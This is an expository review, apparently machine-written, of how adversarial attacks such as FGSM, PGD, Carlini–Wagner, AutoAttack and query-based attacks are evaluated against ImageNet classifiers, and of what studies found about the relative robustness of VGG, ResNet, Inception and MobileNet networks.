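Su and colleagues tested targeted FGSM with random target classes at several perturbation limits. It succeeded in under 3% of cases at every setting on all 18 networks. I-FGSM was very effective against all the networks with only ten iterations, and its success rate approached 100% in their distance experiments. Testing with targeted FGSM alone would have made undefended ImageNet networks look almost immune.

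Targeted FGSM became less successful as the perturbation limit grew, which could not happen with a perfect attack. The gradient describes the network only near the original image. A long step in that direction can end where the gradient is different, often in a wrong class other than the target. Untargeted FGSM did not show this decline.

An iterated attack also needs a suitable step size. Su and colleagues divided ε by the number of steps T, so the steps add up to exactly ε. With ten steps, a pixel value that moves the wrong way once ends at no more than 0.8ε. Dong and colleagues used 20 steps of 0.15ε in their white-box tests. Those steps add up to 3ε, more than the 2ε a value needs to cross the whole permitted range, from −ε to +ε. A step size of ε can be too large, because each iteration is then another FGSM step and the values may jump back and forth between the two extremes.

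The best step size differs between networks because the loss curves more sharply in some than in others. An attack that uses the same step size on every network could therefore find most of the adversarial examples for a ResNet and miss many for a MobileNet, or the reverse. A simple check is to double the number of iterations and try a few step sizes on each network until the success rate stops rising.

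Restarts help when an attack gets stuck. PGD starts from a random point, so a researcher can run it several times on an image and count a success if any run works. If each run has a 20% chance of success, ten independent runs have a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, chance that at least one succeeds. Restarts don't help on images where the attack fails from every starting point. They matter most for networks on which single runs are unreliable, so a ranking based on one run may partly measure how easy each network is to optimise against.

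### The loss and the confidence parameter

The loss also affects how well the attack works, because networks produce logits on different scales. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 changes neither its predicted labels nor any minimum adversarial distance, since the highest logit stays the highest. But it makes the softmax probabilities far more extreme, and an attack that relies on them may fail.

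FGSM and PGD normally use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. With two classes and a margin m, the gradient of this loss with respect to the margin has magnitude 1/(1 + eᵐ). At a margin of 1.1 this is about 0.25. Multiplying the margin by 100 raises it to 110 and reduces the gradient's magnitude to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. FGSM then takes the sign of zero, leaves the image unchanged and fails. An attack using a loss based directly on the margin would still work on this network because the gradient stays usable.

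The Carlini–Wagner attack uses logits directly but has a related problem when the attacker sets its confidence parameter κ (kappa). In the version that Su and colleagues used, the part of the objective that rewards misclassification is

f(x) = max(highest other logit − target logit, −κ)

With κ = 0, the attack only needs to raise the target class's logit to match the highest other logit, whereas κ = 40 requires the target logit to be 40 units above every other. Attackers raise κ because an example that fools one network by a wide margin is more likely to fool another, but a higher κ requires a larger change to the image and makes the attack fail more often.

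At κ = 0, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time on almost all 18 networks. At κ = 40, its success rate was close to zero on MobileNet-0.50-160, a version 1 MobileNet with half the usual width, 160-pixel inputs and about 1.4 million parameters. This network was among the most vulnerable in the comparison when measured by the size of the change needed to fool it, but the success rate alone makes it look like one of the most robust.

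Su and colleagues explain the contradiction by the range of the logits, which differs between networks. A gap of 40 may be easy to reach on a network whose logits are widely spread and almost impossible on one whose logits lie close together. For example, if the attack could open a gap of at most 10 on a network, multiplying the network's logits by 4 would raise that gap to 40 without changing the label of any image. The attack at κ = 40 would then fail on the original network and succeed on the scaled one. Su and colleagues conclude that the success rate at a large κ can't be used to measure robustness.

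The error made a very small network look more robust than it was. A reader who saw only the κ = 40 result could have cited it as evidence that smaller networks are harder to fool.

### Query limits

Attacks that use only a network's outputs are limited in both perturbation size and number of queries. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, therefore define success by up to three conditions: the label is wrong, the perturbation is within ε, and the attack has used no more than q queries. Papers differ in which of these conditions they apply.

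The success rates reported for two untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, 92.2% for Square Attack and 100% for ZO-ADMM, cannot be compared. Square Attack's rate includes only wrong labels produced by changes within a set distance, while ZO-ADMM's includes any wrong label, however large the change. Without a distance limit, any working attack should reach 100%, so the higher rate does not show that ZO-ADMM is stronger.

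A query limit works much like a perturbation limit. The attack needs a certain number of queries for each image, and the success rate at a limit of q queries is the share of images that need q or fewer. The curves for two networks can cross here too. An attack may succeed on half of one network's images within 50 queries but need thousands for the rest, while on another network it succeeds on none before 200 queries and on all by 500.

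Average query counts can mislead when they cover only successful attacks. If nine images each take 100 queries and a tenth takes 5,000, a limit of 10,000 queries gives a success rate of 100% and an average of 590 queries. A limit of 500 lowers the success rate to 90% and the average to 100. The attack appears to need about a sixth as many queries because the average no longer includes the tenth image.

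The number of queries an attack needs also depends on what the attacker can see. In the results that Mahmood and Rathbun collected, Square Attack, which uses the network's scores, succeeded at least 99% of the time on ResNet50 with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and needed 73 queries on average. RayS, which sees only the predicted label, succeeded on 98.9% of images on Inception-v3 but averaged 748 queries. The networks differ, so these figures don't isolate the effect of hiding the scores, but they show why a success rate near 99% is hard to interpret without knowing how many queries the attack used and what information each one returned.

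### Gradient masking

Under gradient masking, an attack fails even though adversarial examples lie close by. Some defences cause it by design and others by accident.

Suppose, for example, that a defence reduces an image's colour depth by rounding every pixel value to one of eight levels before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to a value usually leaves its rounded level the same, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, and FGSM and PGD can't use it to choose how to change the image. But the attacker can still push values across the rounding thresholds, and the network may be as easy to fool as before.

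JPEG compression can cause a similar problem. Defences that resize images randomly or add random noise produce a different gradient each time, so a step that helps with one random draw may not help with the next. Very large logits can also mask gradients without any change to the image, as the earlier example of multiplication by 100 showed.

Training can have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues tested an Inception-v3 that had been adversarially trained with a single-step attack. FGSM succeeded on only 6% of its images, compared with 97% for the standard network, but I-FGSM still succeeded on 97% and the ℓ2 form of PGD on 100%. The average change that PGD needed rose from 1.80 to 3.89, so the training made the network about twice as hard to fool, although it looked nearly immune under FGSM.

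Zhang and colleagues don't call this gradient masking, and the network may instead have learned to classify the particular images that FGSM produces while staying vulnerable to others nearby. In either case, the 6% is much better evidence about FGSM than about the network's minimum adversarial distances.

A researcher can look for several warning signs:

- The success rate falls as the perturbation limit rises, although every smaller change is still allowed.
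- The rate stays well below 100% at a huge limit. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every photograph into the same grey square, and no network can classify identical squares as different objects.
- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterated one at the same limit.
- A query-based or transfer attack fools the network on many images where the white-box attack fails, although the white-box attacker could have used the same altered images.

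The first two signs are easy to spot on a plot of success rate against ε. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends extending the curve until the success rate reaches 100%. The signs show that the attack is missing adversarial examples, but not why. In Su and colleagues' tests, targeted FGSM showed the first sign on undefended networks, where a crude attack is a more likely cause than masked gradients. An attack can also be weak without showing any of the signs, since several weak attacks may miss the same examples.

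### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, reduces several of these problems by running four attacks in sequence. An image counts as fooled if any of them succeeds, so one attack's failure matters less.

The first two are forms of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically, starting with large steps and shortening them when progress stalls. One uses cross-entropy as its loss. The other uses a ratio of differences between logits, so the scale of the logits cancels out. In its basic form, this loss divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. For a correctly classified image with top logits of 12, 10 and 4, it is (12 − 10)/(12 − 4), or 0.25. If all the logits are ten times larger, it is 20/80, which is also 0.25. Multiplying a network's logits by a constant therefore does not weaken this attack.

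The third attack in AutoAttack searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the network assign it to another class. The fourth, Square Attack, can find adversarial examples that the others miss because of gradient masking. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so two groups that test the same network at the same perturbation limit should get nearly the same result.

A fixed set of attacks can't cover every defence, so researchers also use adaptive attacks, which they design for a particular defence. Dong and colleagues describe two common techniques. One, called BPDA, replaces an unusable gradient with an approximation. For the rounding defence, the attacker rounds the image when computing the network's output but computes the gradient as if rounding left the values unchanged. The other, EOT, handles random defences by averaging the gradient over many random draws, so that the attack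 follows a direction that works for most of them.

The standard networks in the size comparisons have no rounding step or random defence, so AutoAttack or a well-tuned PGD should usually be enough. The choice of loss still matters, because the κ result shows that the scale of the logits differs even among undefended networks.

Scionis and colleagues object to AutoAttack as a standard test because researchers usually run it at one perturbation limit, it doesn't estimate how many adversarial examples it missed, and it uses a fixed amount of computation. They instead use a large pool of attacks that each look for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and for each image they keep the shortest distance any attack found. The resulting curve, which they call the attack frontier, is the best available estimate of the true curve.

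They then score each attack by how close its curve comes to the frontier. Model A from the earlier example shows how the score works. Its average distance is 4.5/255, and every image fails by 8/255. Suppose that a weaker attack finds changes of 2/255 for the easy half and 8/255 for the other half, which gives an average of 5/255. Its score is

(8 − 5) ÷ (8 − 4.5) = 0.86

where 1 would mean that the attack matched the frontier everywhere. With this score they select small groups of attacks that do well within a fixed number of queries. Here a query is one forward or backward pass through the network, so the count applies to white-box attacks too.

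On 13 defended networks not used to choose the groups, the ℓ2 group matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 with 4,000 queries, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. For the ℓ∞ norm, the groups matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 networks. For the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all values, they did so on 8 networks with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000.

These results suggest that AutoAttack misses some vulnerability, at least on defended networks. The new method can also miss some, because the frontier comes from the same pool of known attacks. If all of them miss an adversarial example, the frontier will not include it, so a score of 1 does not guarantee that the distances are the true minimum.

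Scionis and colleagues also rank defences without choosing an ε. At each limit they take the highest robust accuracy that any network achieves, then measure how far each network falls short of this best curve over the whole range. This gives a more stable ranking than using a single limit does. But it again reduces a curve to one number, so for models A and B it would not show that each is better over part of the range.

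### Attacks compared with random noise

Some tests of robustness add random noise to images instead of computing an attack. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared the two methods on ResNet50 and VGG19, a 19-layer relative of VGG16. They first ran a gradient-based attack on ImageNet validation images and found adversarial examples for 94.2% of them on ResNet50 and 97.07% on VGG19.

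For each image on which the attack had succeeded, the researchers drew 2,000 random changes with ℓ2 norms up to ten times that of the adversarial change. They counted the image as misclassified if any of these random changes produced a wrong label. This happened for only 2.5% of the images on ResNet50 and 1.4% on VGG19. It almost never happened when the random changes were limited to one, two or five times the adversarial norm.

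The number of pixel values explains much of this. Near the image, the boundary between two classes is roughly flat, and the attack moves the image straight towards it. Random noise spreads its length over all 150,528 directions, so the part that lies along the attack's direction is typically about 1/388 of the total length (√150,528 ≈ 388). Noise ten times as long as the attack therefore typically moves the image by about 2.6% of the distance to the boundary, and is as likely to move it away as towards it. Sutton and colleagues prove that the chance of crossing a flat boundary falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

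The flat boundary is only an approximation. If the boundary were flat, noise ten times as long as the attack would typically cover 18% of the distance to it on CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 values, and crossing would be extremely rare, even in 2,000 draws. Yet in the typical two-class problem built from CIFAR-10, noise of this size fooled the network on about 41% of the attackable images. The real boundaries probably curve. The attack may also have missed the shortest route, in which case the noise was more than ten times the true minimum distance. The result still agrees with the theory in direction, since noise did far less damage on the larger ImageNet images.

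Noise would also be a poor way to rank the two ImageNet networks. VGG19 had the higher success rate under attack but the lower one under noise. Sutton and colleagues scaled the noise to the adversarial change for each network and image, so a network that needs only small adversarial changes also received less noise. Their results show how much less effective random changes are than adversarial ones on the same network, but not which network better tolerates a given amount of noise.

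The attack's success rate also depends on the perturbation limit. When only changes with an ℓ∞ norm below 0.1 (about 25 brightness levels) are counted, the attack succeeded on 93.3% of images for ResNet50 and 94.3% for VGG19. This limit narrows the gap between the networks from 2.9 percentage points to 1.0. The attack failed on some images even when changes of any size were counted. Those failures are probably due to limitations of this particular attack, because Zhang and colleagues' PGD attack succeeded on every correctly classified image for a similar ResNet50.

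## What direct attacks on Inception, VGG, ResNet and MobileNet found

In a direct attack, the attacker uses the target network's own gradients or its outputs in response to queries. Most studies of direct attacks find MobileNets easy to fool. However, several find VGG, the largest family, about as easy to fool, and some networks with fewer than 30 million parameters much harder. The ranking varies between studies, with VGG's position varying most.

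### How large a change each network needs

Su and colleagues ran the widest of these comparisons in 2018, on 18 networks from seven families, ranging from 0.5 million to 144 million parameters. They measured the smallest change that made each network predict a randomly chosen target class, using I-FGSM for ℓ∞ distances and Carlini–Wagner for ℓ2 distances. On 100 images they also computed CLEVER scores, which don't require an attack and estimate a distance within which no change can fool the network.

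They concluded that a network's design matters more than its size, because networks of the same family had similar robustness despite their different sizes. AlexNet, with 60 million parameters, was the most robust of the 18 networks. ResNet152 has almost as many parameters (60.6 million) but was much easier to fool. MobileNet-0.50-160, the half-width MobileNet from the κ example, was more vulnerable than AlexNet on every measure. Its top-1 accuracy of 59.1% is close to AlexNet's 56.9%, but it has about 43 times fewer parameters. That pair fits the idea that light networks are easier to fool, but size doesn't explain the difference between AlexNet and ResNet152.

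The best-known result of the study is a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Su and colleagues took the networks on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that no other network beat on both accuracy and distance. There were six: AlexNet, VGG16, VGG19, ResNet152, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet, which an automated search designed. Through these six points they fitted

ℓ∞ distance = 0.062 + 0.029 × ln(classification error)

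where the classification error is 1 minus the top-1 accuracy. The formula gives about 0.038 for AlexNet, 0.026 for VGG16, 0.018 for ResNet152 and 0.011 for NASNet, or roughly 10, 7, 5 and 3 brightness levels. Halving the error costs 0.029 × ln 2, or about 0.02.

This is weaker evidence for a general trade-off than it looks, because a Pareto frontier always slopes downwards. Suppose five networks have accuracies of 50%, 60%, 70%, 75% and 80%, and distances of 1, 5, 2, 4 and 3. Across all five, accuracy and distance have a slight positive correlation. But the frontier consists of the networks with accuracies of 60%, 75% and 80%, whose distances are 5, 4 and 3, so a line fitted to these alone makes more accurate networks appear less robust. The fit to the real networks leaves out 12 of the 18 because they lie below the frontier.

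The smallest MobileNet is a clear exception to the trade-off. It has the lowest accuracy, 41.5%, and the formula would give it a distance of 0.046, more than AlexNet's, but AlexNet was the most robust network. The formula also can't hold for networks that are much more accurate, since it reaches a distance of zero at 88.2% accuracy. It describes how robust the best networks of 2018 were at each level of accuracy.

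The trend held when Su and colleagues repeated the analysis on their common subset of 327 images, and again when they used the least likely class as the target. However, they print the same ℓ∞ formula for both checks, with a slope of 0.043 instead of 0.029, although the images and targets differ. One of the two formulas is probably a copying mistake.

The three MobileNets differ in both width and input resolution, so either could cause a difference in robustness, and comparing them can't isolate the effect of making a network lighter. The smallest has a quarter of the usual width and takes 128×128 images, the middle one has half the usual width and takes 160×160 images, and the largest has full width and takes 224×224 images. The comparison doesn't test depth either, because the "layer counts" listed for the three networks are only image resolutions.

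Their correction for image size also creates a bias towards networks with smaller images. They divided each ℓ2 distance by the number of pixels, but the ℓ2 norm grows only with the square root of that number when every value changes by the same amount. In the earlier example, a change of 8/255 in every value had a norm of 12.2 on a 224×224 image and 16.2 on a 299×299 image. Dividing by 50,176 and 89,401 pixels gives 0.00024 and 0.00018, so the network with the larger image looks 25% less robust although the attacker changed every value equally. A network with 128×128 images would likewise look 75% more robust than one with 224×224 images. The correction therefore favoured the smaller MobileNets, but MobileNet-0.50-160 still did badly. The correction doesn't affect the ℓ∞ distances.

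Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, attacks needed slightly larger ℓ∞ changes to fool deeper networks. (DenseNets connect each layer in a block to all the later ones.) Depth and parameter count mostly rise together in these families, so either could explain the result. ResNet152, for example, has three times as many layers as ResNet50 and 2.4 times as many parameters.

### The opposite result from 2016

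Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion two years earlier. They attacked AlexNet, VGG16, VGG19, two versions of GoogLeNet (the first Inception network), and ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers. Fooling the more accurate networks generally required larger changes to the image. All eight networks took 224×224 images, so input size could not distort the comparison. They briefly retrained AlexNet, which normally takes slightly larger images, to accept this size.

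The three attacks each compute a direction from the gradient at the original image, then move the image in that direction until its label changes. The first is FGSM with an adjustable step size. The second uses the raw gradient instead of its sign, so it changes the most influential pixels the most. The third also raises the score of the most similar wrong class. It succeeded on nearly 100% of the images for every network.

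They illustrate the result with a photograph of a tiger shark, attacked with the raw gradient:

| Network | Top-1 error | Largest change (brightness levels) | ℓ2 norm (0–255 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 31.6% | 1 | 15.84 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.1% | 3 | 60.93 |
| ResNet50 | 27.1% | 5 | 111.43 |
| ResNet152 | 25.1% | 9 | 165.93 |

For VGG16, the attack changed no value by more than one level, so it changed only about 251 (15.84 squared) of the image's 150,528 values. Fooling ResNet152 took a change more than ten times as long. The average length over all images generally rose with accuracy, but the size of that rise can't be judged from a single photograph, and the researchers may have picked a striking one.

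The amount of change needed to fool a network on this image doesn't follow the network's size. VGG16 has about 20 times as many parameters as GoogLeNet and nearly the same accuracy, but a much smaller change was enough to fool it.

Rozsa and colleagues took their 10,000 images from the training set, ten per class, and used only images that all eight networks classified correctly. Testing on training images is probably the study's most serious weakness. Training had already fitted the networks' weights to these images, and the more accurate networks may have fitted them more closely, with wider margins than on new photographs. The greater robustness of the ResNets might partly reflect this closer fit.

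The attacks never correct their direction, so they also give only upper estimates of the minimum adversarial distance. If the loss curves more sharply in a ResNet than in VGG16, a straight path will miss the nearest boundary by more in the ResNet and make it look more robust than it is. Su and colleagues avoided both problems by using validation images and iterated attacks, but they compared distances only for targeted attacks, which matters for the disagreement over VGG.

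### White-box success rates for Inception and MobileNet

In a 2024 white-box study, Juraev and colleagues attacked 14 networks from the VGG, Inception and MobileNet families with FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner. They used 1,000 images, one per class, that all 14 networks classified correctly. Every success rate is therefore a share of the same 1,000 images, which are probably easier to classify than average. The average success rates across the attacks were as follows.

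| Network | Parameters (millions) | Top-5 accuracy | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet v2 | 3.5 | 90.3% | 97.63% |
| MobileNet v3 (small) | 2.5 | 87.4% | 92.27% |
| MobileNet v3 (large) | 5.5 | 91.3% | 91.10% |
| Inception-v3 | 27.2 | 93.5% | 73.33% |
| Inception-v4 | 42.7 | 95.3% | 48.57% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 55.8 | 95.3% | 40.23% |

These results seem to strongly support the claim about light networks. Attacks succeed more often on all three MobileNets than on any of the three Inception networks, and among the Inception networks the success rate falls as size increases. The gap between MobileNet v2 and Inception-v3 is 24 percentage points, far more than sampling error on 1,000 images could produce.

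The low success rates are themselves a reason to doubt these results. None of these networks has a defence, and Carlini–Wagner has no fixed perturbation limit, so it should succeed close to 100% of the time. If it did here, and if each average is a plain mean of the three attacks, FGSM and PGD would have averaged only about 10% on Inception-ResNet-v2, from (3 × 40.23 − 100)/2. The same calculation gives 23% for Inception-v4 and 60% for Inception-v3.

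Ten percent would be very low for two gradient attacks on an undefended network. If those two attacks did better than that, Carlini–Wagner must have failed on many images, which suggests too few iterations or poor settings. Su and colleagues had nearly 100% success with Carlini–Wagner on almost all their networks, including the same three Inception designs, even though they used random targets, which made the task harder.

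A small perturbation limit could account for part of the shortfall. In one illustration, Juraev and colleagues raised PGD's limit from 0.01 to 0.04. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.01 is about 2.6 brightness levels, which is usually still enough for well-tuned PGD to fool an undefended network. They don't give iteration counts or step sizes, and the text doesn't break down the Inception and MobileNet averages by attack, so readers can't tell which attack failed.

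Weak attack settings affect the networks unequally. A success rate of 97.63% can't rise much with a better attack, but Inception-v3's true rate at the same limits could be anywhere from 73% to 100%. The higher success rates of these particular attacks on MobileNets therefore don't establish that Inception-v3's minimum adversarial distances are larger, though they may be.

Among the MobileNets, there is little evidence that attack success rate depends on size. MobileNet v3 small has fewer parameters and lower accuracy than v2, but its attack success rate is five points lower. The two forms of v3 differ by only 1.2 points, which could easily be chance, and ruling that out would require results for individual images. Juraev and colleagues attribute v3's advantage to design changes, but they didn't test those changes one at a time.

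### Attack time and the amount of noise

Juraev and colleagues also treat the time an attack takes as a measure of robustness. The average was 1.91 seconds on Inception-v3, 2.40 on Inception-v4 and 3.50 on Inception-ResNet-v2. These times largely reflect how much computation each network requires. A gradient attack must run a forward and a backward pass through the network at every step, and each pass takes longer in a larger network. If each step takes 0.1 seconds on one network and 0.2 seconds on another, an attack that fools both at step 20 takes 2 seconds on the first and 4 seconds on the second.

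The number of steps, or the attack time divided by the time of a single pass, would be a fairer measure than attack time alone. Among the MobileNets, attack time didn't follow the success rate. That would be expected if attack time depends mainly on how fast each network runs.

Their other measure is the "noise rate", which is 1 minus the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. The average noise rate was 0.00907 for Inception-v3 and 0.00976 for Inception-ResNet-v2, a difference of under 8%. FGSM and PGD have a fixed perturbation limit, and FGSM always uses nearly all of it, so the noise they add depends more on the limit than on the network.

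The amount of noise an attack adds is more informative when the attack keeps reducing it. *From Attack to Defense* (Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2024) used SimBA, HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack, which need only the network's outputs. HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack, unlike SimBA, use only the predicted label. They start from an image that is already misclassified and move it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. The remaining difference between the two images is an upper estimate of the change the network can resist.

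The researchers again chose 1,000 images that all the compared networks classified correctly. The table gives the mean noise rate plus or minus one standard deviation and lists the networks in order of size.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | SimBA | HopSkipJump | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 143.7 | 0.035 ± 0.041 | 0.024 ± 0.036 | 0.027 ± 0.039 |
| ResNet152 | 60.2 | 0.039 ± 0.043 | 0.055 ± 0.061 | 0.062 ± 0.069 |
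| Inception-v3 | 27.2 | 0.038 ± 0.046 | 0.058 ± 0.071 | 0.071 ± 0.091 |
| Xception | 22.9 | 0.050 ± 0.048 | 0.083 ± 0.080 | 0.088 ± 0.091 |
| DenseNet | 14.1 or 29.0 | 0.036 ± 0.040 | 0.081 ± 0.077 | 0.091 ± 0.086 |
| GoogLeNet | 6.6 | 0.045 ± 0.044 | 0.081 ± 0.088 | 0.088 ± 0.093 |
| MobileNet v2 | 3.5 | 0.029 ± 0.036 | 0.028 ± 0.038 | 0.031 ± 0.044 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2.3 | 0.021 ± 0.031 | 0.015 ± 0.029 | 0.017 ± 0.033 |

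ShuffleNet v2, another network for phones, took the least noise to fool under all three attacks, and MobileNet v2 also took little. But VGG19 took slightly less than MobileNet v2 under HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack, although it has 41 times as many parameters. GoogLeNet took almost three times as much noise as MobileNet v2, with fewer than twice as many parameters.

Neither accuracy nor depth explains the order much better. GoogLeNet has a lower top-5 accuracy (89.5%) than MobileNet v2 (90.3%). It has 22 layers, while VGG19 has 19, MobileNet v2 has 53 and ShuffleNet v2 has 65. Depthwise separable convolutions, the basic block of MobileNet, don't alone make a network easy to fool, because Xception is also built from them and needed as much noise as any network in the table.

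The standard deviations are about as large as the means or larger, but they probably describe the spread between images, not the uncertainty of the means. With 1,000 images, the standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by √1,000 (about 32). Under HopSkipJump, this gives 95% intervals of 0.028 ± 0.002 for MobileNet v2 and 0.081 ± 0.005 for GoogLeNet, so the difference between them is real for this attack. VGG19 and MobileNet v2, at 0.024 and 0.028, are too close for a firm ranking, and their order reverses under SimBA.

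Noise can't be negative, so a standard deviation larger than the mean implies that most images need little noise and a few need a great deal. Those few raise the average substantially, so medians would describe the typical image better. The spread is also wide enough that many images must have needed more noise on MobileNet v2 than others did on GoogLeNet.

Juraev and colleagues divide the eight networks into light, middle and heavy groups, and conclude that the middle group is the most robust. Their list of networks wrongly puts DenseNet-169, with 14.1 million parameters, in the heavy group, although Inception-v3 and Xception have more parameters and are in the middle group. But their table of noise rates lists DenseNet-161, which has 29.0 million parameters according to Su and colleagues. Moving DenseNet to the middle group would lower the heavy group's average noise rate under HopSkipJump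 from 0.053 to 0.040 and leave the middle group's almost unchanged at 0.076. This would strengthen the main finding, because attacks on the remaining heavy networks, VGG19 and ResNet152, needed only about half as much noise as attacks on the middle group.

Within each family, deeper networks needed more noise. On a photograph of an airship, HopSkipJump needed a noise rate of 8.4% for ResNet18, 16.3% for ResNet50 and 28.6% for ResNet152. These figures are several times the averages in the table, so the photograph was unusually hard to attack. HopSkipJump also ran for only 20 iterations. If it approaches the original image more slowly on deep networks, a longer attack might have removed some of the extra noise.

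### How many queries the attacks need

Query counts measure the attacker's effort regardless of how fast the network runs. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Square Attack and competing attacks on Inception-v3, ResNet50 and a version of VGG16 with batch normalisation, which rescales the values passing through each layer to a standard mean and spread. They took 1,000 validation images, dropped those that the network misclassified, and allowed up to 10,000 queries per remaining image. The perturbation limit was 0.05 for ℓ∞ attacks and 5 for ℓ2 attacks. Each cell below gives the failure rate, followed by the average number of queries in successful attacks.

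| Attack | Norm | Inception-v3 | ResNet50 | VGG16 with batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | ℓ∞ | 0.3%; 197 | 0.0%; 73 | 0.0%; 31 |
| SignHunter | ℓ∞ | 1.0%; 471 | 0.1%; 129 | 0.3%; 95 |
| Bandits | ℓ∞ | 3.4%; 957 | 1.4%; 727 | 2.0%; 394 |
| Square Attack | ℓ2 | 7.1%; 1,100 | 0.7%; 616 | 0.8%; 377 |
| Bandits | ℓ2 | 9.8%; 1,486 | 6.8%; 939 | 10.2%; 511 |
| SimBA-DCT | ℓ2 | 35.5%; 651 | 12.7%; 582 | 7.9%; 452 |

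SignHunter and Bandits estimate the gradient from the network's scores. SimBA-DCT is a form of SimBA that adds smooth wave patterns instead of changing single pixels. Every attack in the table needed the most queries on Inception-v3 and the fewest on VGG16. Two other ℓ∞ attacks that Andriushchenko and colleagues list give the same order. VGG16, the easiest of the three networks to attack, has by far the most parameters.

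Square Attack's ℓ∞ version failed on at most 0.3% of images for Inception-v3, ResNet50 and VGG16, so the three networks look equally weak by success rate. They differed in the median number of queries the attack needed, which was 24 for Inception-v3, 11 for ResNet50 and 1 for VGG16. Square Attack begins by covering the image with randomly coloured vertical stripes, one pixel wide, and on VGG16 this first guess was enough for at least half of the images.

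An attack that needs fewer queries on one network than on another doesn't always fail less often there. Under the ℓ2 limit, the Bandits attack's successes on VGG16 took about a third as many queries as those on Inception-v3, but it failed slightly more often on VGG16, on about a tenth of the images.

Query averages also understate Inception-v3's resistance because they exclude failed attacks. SimBA-DCT, for example, failed against Inception-v3 on 35.5% of images. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore recalculated the ℓ2 averages using only images on which Square Attack, Bandits and SimBA-DCT all succeeded. Square Attack then needed an average of 352 queries for Inception-v3, 287 for ResNet50 and 217 for VGG16. The order of the networks was unchanged, but the differences between them were much smaller.

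Inception-v3's larger input accounts for part of its advantage. An ℓ2 limit of 5, spread evenly over the image, allows a change of about 3.3 brightness levels per value at 224×224 but only 2.5 at 299×299. An ℓ∞ limit allows the same change per value at both sizes, but the attack still has to search over 1.8 times as many values for the larger image. ResNet50 and VGG16 normally take images of the same size, so input size can't explain the gap between those two.

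Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern with SimBA in 2019. ResNet50 and DenseNet-121 were about equally easy to fool, although DenseNet-121 has only 8.2 million parameters, about a third as many as ResNet50. Inception-v3 is about as large as ResNet50 but was much harder to fool, with some images needing more than 10,000 queries. Again, Inception-v3 took larger images, and each SimBA step changes only one colour value of one pixel, which is a smaller part of a 299×299 image.

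*Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) compared two networks without this difference in input size: EfficientNet-b3, which has about 12 million parameters, and VGG16, which has 138 million. The images came from 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and were all cropped to 224×224. The attacks used only the predicted label. For each network, the researchers drew 1,000 images that it had classified correctly, and counted an attack as successful if the ℓ2 norm of the change was at most 10% of the image's norm.

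| Attack, after 1,000 queries | Success rate on EfficientNet-b3 | Success rate on VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 24.6% | 40.8% |
| Sign-Opt | 7.3% | 15.7% |
| Boundary Attack | 3.4% | 9.0% |
| SQBA, helped by ResNet18 | 55.2% | 80.9% |

The limit allows large changes. A grey image with every value at 0.5 has an ℓ2 norm of about 194, so the attacker could change it by 19.4, almost four times the limit for Square Attack. The success rates are low because the attacks had few queries and little information. More queries would probably raise all the rates, but the much smaller EfficientNet-b3 was harder to fool under every attack and at all five query limits that Park and colleagues tested.

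SQBA, the paper's own attack, guides its search with gradients from a second network, so its result partly depends on how well those gradients transfer to the target. HopSkipJump uses no second network, and its 16-point gap is too large to be explained by sampling error. EfficientNet-b3 is also more accurate on these classes (83.6% compared with 79.0%), and its design is several years newer. The comparison therefore shows that a lighter network can be harder to attack, but it doesn't establish that being lighter is the reason.

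### Light networks on other datasets

MobileNet's ranking is less consistent outside ImageNet. Juraev and colleagues also trained their networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. On these datasets, HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack needed more noise to fool the light networks than the middle and heavy ones, which reverses the ImageNet result. Under SimBA, the middle group remained the most robust.

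Park and colleagues found the lighter network less robust on CIFAR-10. With 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump fooled MobileNet v2 on 85.6% of images and ResNet18, which has at least about three times as many parameters, on 60.5%. The other attacks also succeeded more often on MobileNet v2, even though its clean accuracy was slightly higher. Park and colleagues used weights published by others, while Juraev and colleagues trained their own and compared MobileNet with different networks. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that the particular weights can matter as much as the architecture.

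*Testing the limits* (Zarras, 2025) compared MobileNet v2 and VGG11 with three simpler networks under white-box attacks such as PGD, using handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. The simpler networks sometimes did better than the more complex ones. The images are much smaller than ImageNet photographs and each dataset has only ten classes, so the result is weak evidence about the ImageNet ranking.

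El Khayati, Semma and colleagues (2026), in *Threats to Arabic Handwriting Recognition*, attacked four small networks with 1.2 to 2.5 million parameters. On one set of handwritten letters, Square Attack succeeded on 75.7% of images for MobileNet v3 small and 56.0% for SqueezeNet, the smallest of the four. On the other set, all four rates were between 94% and 97%. The study tested no large networks, so these rates can't show that small networks are weaker than large ones.

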